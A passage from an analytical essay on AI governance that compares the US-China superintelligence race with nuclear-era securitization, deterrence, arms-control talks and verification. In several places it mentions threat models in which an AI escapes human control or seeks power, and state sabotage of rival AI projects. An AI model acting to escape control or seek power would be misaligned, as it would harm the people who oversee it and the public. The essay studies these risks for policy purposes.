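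If officials mainly feared losing control of AI, it would matter little which side of the border a model ran on, and the rules would have to cover development at home. Rules about what may leave the country make more sense if officials worry that others will acquire Chinese technology. The restrictions on American chips work the same way. Each government has placed its firmest limits on what the other can obtain, as Sears would expect, even though only one of them openly talks about a race.

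### The warning becomes a reason to race

"Situational Awareness", a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is the clearest case of accepting the danger and concluding that the answer is to race. He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He accepted that people might lose control of it, but thought researchers could solve the problem if they had some time. With a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, a country could spend six months on safety. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted a large American government project, with tight secrecy, to stay ahead of China.

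This argument has the same structure as the case for deterrence. Brodie accepted the scientists' description of the bomb and used it to argue for a guaranteed ability to retaliate, much as Aschenbrenner accepted the description of superintelligence and used it to argue for a lead. Aschenbrenner's referent object was also familiar from the Cold War: "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

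Futerman criticized the essay in Sears's terms a few weeks later, counting 31 uses of "national security", six of "humanity" and seven of "existential". Three of those seven concerned a race with China, and only one clearly concerned the risk that AI poses to humankind. Futerman argued that the essay was a securitizing move as well as a forecast, because the race it described would become more likely if officials believed it.

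Futerman also doubted that a government would ever use its lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb, and Americans in 1960 believed in a missile gap that did not exist. Officials who have told the public that survival depends on being ahead will find it hard to say that they are far enough ahead to slow down. Futerman added that if superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner suggested, a rival would have a strong reason to attack before anyone finished building it.

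Futerman used Aschenbrenner's own forecast about cost to argue against him. If only an enormous government project could produce superintelligence, declining to declare an emergency might be enough to delay it. This argument has weakened since, because private companies have raised very large sums without such a project.

Some readers objected that Futerman had partly settled the question by definition. Sears's term "macrosecuritization failure" includes the failure to reduce the danger, so showing that the national framing leads to failure in his sense does not show that it leaves people less safe. Futerman conceded that the wording was poor and the definition slippery. Others thought the real disagreement was over whether researchers can make superintelligence safe within months, a technical question that the history of the bomb cannot settle. If they can, a lead is worth having; otherwise,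 it only determines which country causes the disaster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why countries can believe in the danger and still race. They begin with the view of those who favour racing, who see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 3 points if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing brings more points whatever the rival does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3.

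The extinction warning changes these numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each country would lose 20 points in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one country races and 15 per cent if both do. Each country's expected loss is then 2 points in the first case and 3 in the second.

| A country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
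| Races | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

A country now does better to hold back if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it still does better to race, because the danger exists anyway and stopping would only give up its chance of winning. A government can therefore fully believe the warning and still race if it expects the other side to do so. The warning makes an agreement far more valuable, but it does not make the other side's promise any easier to trust. Stopping alone would make sense only if a second racer added much more danger, raising the chance of catastrophe above 20 per cent in this example.

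Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves conclude that racing is in no country's interest. They argue that a race adds other risks, including preventive war, and that the winner may not gain complete dominance. They also stress that it is a mistake to treat a rival's decision as fixed, because a country that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join. Their argument is persuasive for a government willing to test whether the other side would stop, but officials can easily decline to make that test, as they did after Stimson's proposal of September 1945.

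The prediction has held well among strategists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) even proposes a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is too early to judge whether the prediction holds for governments, because it concerns officials who believe the warning. The Trump administration has mostly argued for racing to gain power and prosperity, so there is little sign that it fears extinction by AI the way American officials came to fear nuclear annihilation after 1950.

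### Developers who want to slow down

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies publicly supported slowing development. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people who accept the warning will use it to justify racing. It is also unexpected given Sears's second variable, since these executives control the organizations with the most to gain from speed. In the nuclear case, the weapons laboratories generally opposed limits on their work.

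Some of the same people have argued for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, and that OpenAI used the race with China to argue against certain regulations, such as limits on using copyrighted material. The two positions are compatible because, as the numbers above suggest, an executive may prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

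Competition law forbids rival companies to agree to restrict what they produce, so companies that want to slow down together face an obstacle that governments do not. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

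A waiver would be a modest extraordinary measure. The dispute suggests that the state has not accepted the danger from AI as a reason to set normal law aside. By contrast, American officials have been willing to override ordinary trade in chips for national security.

Executives, too, have so far only voiced support for slowing down. As with the great powers, the better test is what each company gives up. If a company delayed a model it expected to profit from while its competitors went ahead, that would be much stronger evidence than a public statement.

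### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first notable AI agreement between the United States and China required almost no concession from either government. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, just as the United States had not wanted the biological weapons it renounced.

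Contacts became more frequent in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing. On the eve of their September summit in Washington, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, wrote that officials had just held a first dialogue on AI while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. (Officials from the Biden administration had already met Chinese counterparts on AI in Geneva in May 2024.)

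The September summit ended on the 25th with a promise of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another round of talks in November and a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which quotes Reuters. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

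The new vocabulary brought the two governments closer to the scientists' warning, which is specifically about superintelligence, but it did not lead to limits. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. The two governments also agreed to discuss how to notify each other of AI incidents.

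On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining the term. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. The same day, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump apparently saw no conflict between agreeing to guardrails with China and rejecting global regulation.

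All of this agrees with the prediction that great powers accept restraint only when it requires them to give up little. A communication channel takes away nothing that either government values, and a promise to establish guardrails leaves their content to be decided later. GCSP's article is more hopeful, arguing that "a shared perception of threat may be sufficient" to bring rivals into talks. The events of 2026 support that claim, because both governments did hold talks, but Sears's theory concerns what they would be willing to give up in those talks.

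Agreements that limit governments very little can lead to ones that limit them more. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. The first limits on their missiles followed in 1972. But by then both sides had built thousands more warheads, and each could destroy the other. On that precedent, the September channel is evidence only that the two governments want to avoid a misunderstanding. The prediction would fail if the guardrails required either government to stop developing a model that it wanted and believed it could build.

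## How far does the nuclear comparison carry over to AI?

The four predictions assume that AI puts governments under much the same pressures as the bomb did. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. These writers often justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm. They add that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful as well as dangerous uses, and matter to the balance of power.

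| Problem | Nuclear history used | A lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a new technology early | The Manhattan Project and the plans of 1946 | Rivals will reject a plan that preserves one country's lead |
| Rivalry between states | Deterrence and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joint limits become possible when rivals see that restraint serves them both |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants | Inspectors would find software harder to monitor than uranium |
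| Safety within a country | The regulation of nuclear power | Developers should show that risks are below a set limit |

Critics object that nuclear weapons are one class of military device, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies would not work for AI, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but predictions based on it hold only if the causes that shaped nuclear policy also operate for AI.

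### A danger without an enemy

A nuclear war starts when a government launches a weapon. A misaligned AI could harm the country that built it without any enemy acting, and a threat of retaliation cannot prevent a disaster that nobody has decided to cause. Each government therefore has a reason of national interest to hold back that no government had in 1946, which should make restraint more likely.

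*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason for doubt, starting from a formula for a nuclear first strike. Let *π* be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of attacking. Attacking pays only if *πV* is greater than (1 − *π*)*D* + *I*, so the prize must be worth more than

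*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *π* is one half, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102. If *D* rises to 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,002. Worse retaliation strengthens the case for waiting, because both sides survive as long as neither attacks. In a race to AGI, a country that waits may still be destroyed in a catastrophe its rival causes, so making the catastrophe worse does not make waiting more attractive in the same way.

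This result depends on the assumption that waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) instead describes the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. It adds that a country has a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments know this. Under those conditions, a rival also has the strongest reason to attack, and the risk of losing control is greatest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

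Self-interest favours restraint only if officials fear their own country's AI systems, and the Copenhagen School would expect them to find a foreign rival easier to fear. Futerman notes in *Against Aschenbrenner* that people who speak for humanity usually cast superintelligence as the threatening "Other". This gives them an enemy to warn about, but superintelligence does not yet exist.

Deterrence can also make rival states the threat again. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction describes a dynamic that may soon exist and does not advocate attacks. States can already threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, for example with cyberattacks, and the threat may discourage dangerous projects. But under such a regime each government has to watch its rival's data centres as well as its own machines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that someone may always miss an important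 message in a crisis. They also suggest that governments might deter each other by training AI systems to act against large numbers of people, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. They concede that countries would train AI systems to favour their own side anyway, so the added danger is unclear.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes three ways a race could go wrong for the United States: it could lose, it could provoke a war that turns nuclear, or the AI could escape human control. The first two are familiar from past arms races, but only the third gives the United States a reason to worry about winning.

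### Companies and their customers

Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes, but private companies build the leading AI systems. This should make restraint easier, because a government can limit a company through ordinary law without giving up a weapon of its own.

AI companies have used national security to argue against such laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines their responses to the American government's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted a plan that would "strengthen American national security", and Amazon wrote that "policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve economic and national security. If officials equate leadership in AI with national security, a rule that slows a company looks like a danger to the country. Security claims usually support requests for exceptional powers, but here companies use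 them to ask the government to do less. This favours the national framing even if nobody declares an emergency.

Some features of the AI industry make it easier to frame AI as a threat to humanity. Futerman points out that AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their products might threaten humanity, so they will find it harder to play down the danger than oil companies did with climate change. Futerman also argues that a moratorium on AGI would affect far fewer people than emergency cuts in greenhouse gases. This is true if we count only the people who build the most advanced systems, but as more businesses rely on AI, more people would be affected by going without the next system.

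Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has ordinary customers. *High vs. Low AGI* separates commercial systems from those that states build for military and intelligence purposes. It draws on a psychological theory that people think about distant things abstractly and familiar things concretely. A European company that has worked happily with Chinese technology, for example, can compare an American warning with its own experience. Commercial use therefore weakens both security framings by keeping much of AI within reach of ordinary politics.

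Commercial ties may do little to calm the rivalry over AI. *High vs. Low AGI* notes that Europe's purchases of Russian gas did not change how Moscow viewed NATO's expansion. Similarly, companies and engineers might agree on safety standards while their governments secretly compete to build more powerful systems. The prediction that officials will focus on a rival would then hold for the most advanced systems, while regulators would treat the rest as ordinary products.

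### What has not happened yet

Several works in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima. After August 1945 it was clear that the bomb worked, and for a few years governments discussed proposals that would normally have looked naive. Warnings about superintelligence still rest mainly on arguments about systems that nobody has built. This weakens the framing of AI as a threat to humanity, since people more readily believe in an emergency after a disaster.

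Hiroshima's effect on that framing is easy to overrate, since few Americans supported control through the Security Council afterwards and Stalin sped up his own programme. An accident with a misaligned AI might also teach a different lesson, because the bomb worked as its makers wanted and the AI would not have. The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 is perhaps a closer comparison. Governments quickly agreed on a treaty, by that September, requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents, but it required little of any of them.

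An agreement is also easier in one respect because nobody has superintelligence. Futerman contrasts this with 1946, when the United States already had bombs to give up. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up a superintelligence, and neither can be sure of winning the race to build one. Of all the differences from 1946, this gives the best reason to think the outcome could be better.

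A ban on superintelligence would leave one of the two countries with better chips and models than the other. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux also argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The leading country may therefore be least willing to stop early, when it would have to give up the least.

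### Inspecting software

Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons in most respects. Nuclear inspectors look for uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them. AI systems are software, and the same computers can train a permitted system or a forbidden one. Once a company has trained a model, anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, can copy it. This makes restraint harder, because governments are reluctant to sign limits that a rival could secretly break.

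Many researchers would therefore inspect the chips, because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and only a few companies make them. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, after studying nuclear inspections, thought a focus on chips could reduce the problem to a level of difficulty that nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues are more guarded, because chips give off no radiation and are therefore harder to detect than uranium, and because hardware controls cannot recall a leaked model.

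AI inspections may be less frightening than nuclear inspections were in 1946, when the Soviet Union feared that a survey of its laboratories would give American bombers a list of targets. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, so inspectors would probably reveal fewer new locations. This advantage would shrink if governments adopted the policy Hendrycks and colleagues describe, since inspections could show a country planning sabotage which data centres matter.

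Secrecy is as unreliable for AI as it was for the bomb. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz summarizes, found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects that the key ideas behind a powerful AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind. That would make it harder to carry out Aschenbrenner's plan to gain a lead and use part of it to work on safety.

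### Disagreement among experts

In 1945 experts disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last and whether the bomb endangered humanity's future, but they soon agreed that it worked. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will behave as warned. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about the argument that an advanced AI will do "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems.

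Disagreement among experts helps governments that want to race, because officials can choose the opinion that suits them, as Truman's government could choose General Groves's estimate of a long monopoly. It also fits the first part of the argument in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, because if experts agree only after companies and armies depend on the technology, their agreement may come too late to change much.

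Critics of the extinction warning may still want action on AI. In April 2024 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, published an article objecting to calling AI an existential threat. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, even such critics accept that AI poses risks to people everywhere. They dispute the size of the danger and therefore the measures it could justify.

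### Does the danger end?

The lock-in article extends its account of nuclear weapons to AI only tentatively, because the two dangers may last for different lengths of time. Nick Bostrom distinguishes "state risks", which last as long as a situation does, from "step risks", which end once people get through a transition. Nuclear war is a state risk because it remains possible as long as countries keep the weapons. People often treat superintelligence as a step risk. If researchers solved the "alignment problem" by getting the first such system to pursue the goals people intend, the worst danger would be over.

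A one-time 10 per cent risk is smaller than a 1 per cent yearly risk that lasts more than eleven years. If superintelligence is a step risk, even a very large effort to get through it safely may be worthwhile, because nobody would have to repeat it. Emergency measures would suit such a danger, since they could end when the transition was complete. Later generations would not have to keep accepting the same gamble, as they do with nuclear weapons.

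The Manhattan Project had an endpoint because a bomb either explodes or does not. Friederich and Dung doubt that AI alignment has one. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), they question five assumptions behind the usual calls to "solve" alignment: that a system is either aligned or not, that alignment is a natural category, that it is mainly a technical problem, that researchers can realistically achieve it, and that they can define it clearly enough to test for it. They think comparing alignment to the Manhattan Project encourages people to develop and use AI faster than is responsible.

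If alignment is a drawn-out process, AI more closely resembles nuclear weapons. Suppose each new generation of systems has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe would be about 18 per cent over ten generations and 64 per cent over fifty. Each company or government would face only the 2 per cent risk and would enjoy the new system's benefits at once, just as a president enjoys whatever peace deterrence brings.

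Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would cause human extinction, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but when somebody reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top. A climber who cared only about the average amount of money would take any step with less than an 80 per cent chance of an explosion, because a 20 per cent chance of five times the money is worth the same on average as staying put.

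The argument for seeking a lead would also be weaker if alignment were a drawn-out process. Six months of safety work might be enough for a single step, but a continuing danger would require the leader to stay ahead and careful indefinitely. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) goes further than Friederich and Dung. He argues that any precise version of the problem is unsolvable, and that solving an apparently solvable version might not prevent harm, because many systems and people can cause damage together even if no single system is misaligned. On this view, no laboratory could end the danger by building an aligned system.

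The strength of these arguments depends on how bad the early failures are. If humanity can survive them, a danger that lasts for decades can give regulators time to learn from them, as they did from plane crashes. If an early failure can wipe out humanity, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, regulators would have no chance to learn from it, however long the danger lasted.

### Emergency or ordinary regulation?

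This disagreement affects whether governments should treat AI as an emergency. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes threat language, which names an enemy, from risk-based framing, which adds safety margins, and from ordinary politics, in which officials weigh safety against other goods and compromise.

The article finds that the choice depends partly on who is speaking. A 2019 report by the American national security commission on AI referred to China 696 times. Passages about military uses made up 10.7 per cent of the coded material, and those about regulation only 3.3 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, military uses made up 1.6 per cent and regulation 20.3 per cent. A government that gives AI policy to its security agencies is therefore likely to receive advice about enemies. This supports Sears's emphasis on domestic actors, although two documents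 from different administrations are not enough to separate the effect of an agency's role from that of party politics.

The article recommends dealing with AI through ordinary policy wherever possible. The Biden order required developers to report on the training and testing of their largest models, much as drug and aircraft companies must report on their products, and this required no emergency. Threat language can divert money to military purposes and let officials avoid scrutiny, while risk language can make people feel permanently insecure. The article concedes that governments would probably have to securitize AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability.

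The main reply is that ordinary politics may be too slow. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that proof that AI is an existential threat may come too late, so it applies the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a serious danger before science has proved it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads easily once its developers release the weights. He proposes a test that both sides could use, in which ordinary governance is working if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm and not working if harm grows faster than oversight.

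Floyd's rule of last resort, that milder measures must fail before exceptional ones become a duty, is harder to apply to AI than to most threats. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* adds that trying milder measures first has a practical benefit, since they may partly deal with the danger. But if the first clear failure is a loss of control, there may be no chance to try another measure. Floyd makes an exception for cases where the evidence already rules out milder measures, but disagreement among experts makes that exception hard to claim for AI. Her theory allows governments to act earlier if exceptional measures have the best prospects, so a pause could be permissible before it became a duty.

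Declaring an emergency helps a government most with things it can do alone, such as funding a national project or restricting exports. It helps much less with the measures the humanity framing requires, which need a rival's consent. Futerman answers the objection that there is too little time for international action by noting that a temporary pause would give governments more time, and that they drew up and negotiated the Baruch Plan in only a year. But those negotiations ended in deadlock.

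Ordinary regulation has a similar weakness. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, the European Union sorts AI systems by risk and checks the riskiest before they reach the market, while the United States has left companies more room to regulate themselves. The two sets of rules do not correspond to each other, and neither stops a race between countries. Stopping one would still require a separate agreement between the great powers.

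For this reason, it helps to distinguish national security, which protects one country, often against another, from international security, which concerns dangers that countries share. Futerman argues that much of AI safety, including companies' own safety policies, could proceed without securitization. A vast government project to build superintelligence would probably require it. If officials use "security" for both a rival's progress and a loss of control over AI, they can use fear of losing control to justify a race that makes that loss more likely.

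Protecting a nation and protecting humanity cannot be completely separated, because the same measure often does both. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a government that makes companies prevent their models from helping people build biological weapons, which protects its own citizens but also makes everyone else safer. Similarly, stronger security for model weights may be aimed at China but also keep them from terrorists. The article therefore argues that national measures can be a step towards international ones, as the American decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969 was towards the Biological Weapons Convention. It also argues that who the government says it is protecting matters less than how it describes the threat and what it does about it.

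Export controls on chips are a hard case because they can slow dangerous work abroad but also preserve the exporting country's lead, and a rival cannot easily tell which purpose matters more. The rival would have more reason to believe the main purpose was to slow dangerous work if the exporting country accepted comparable limits on its own data centres.
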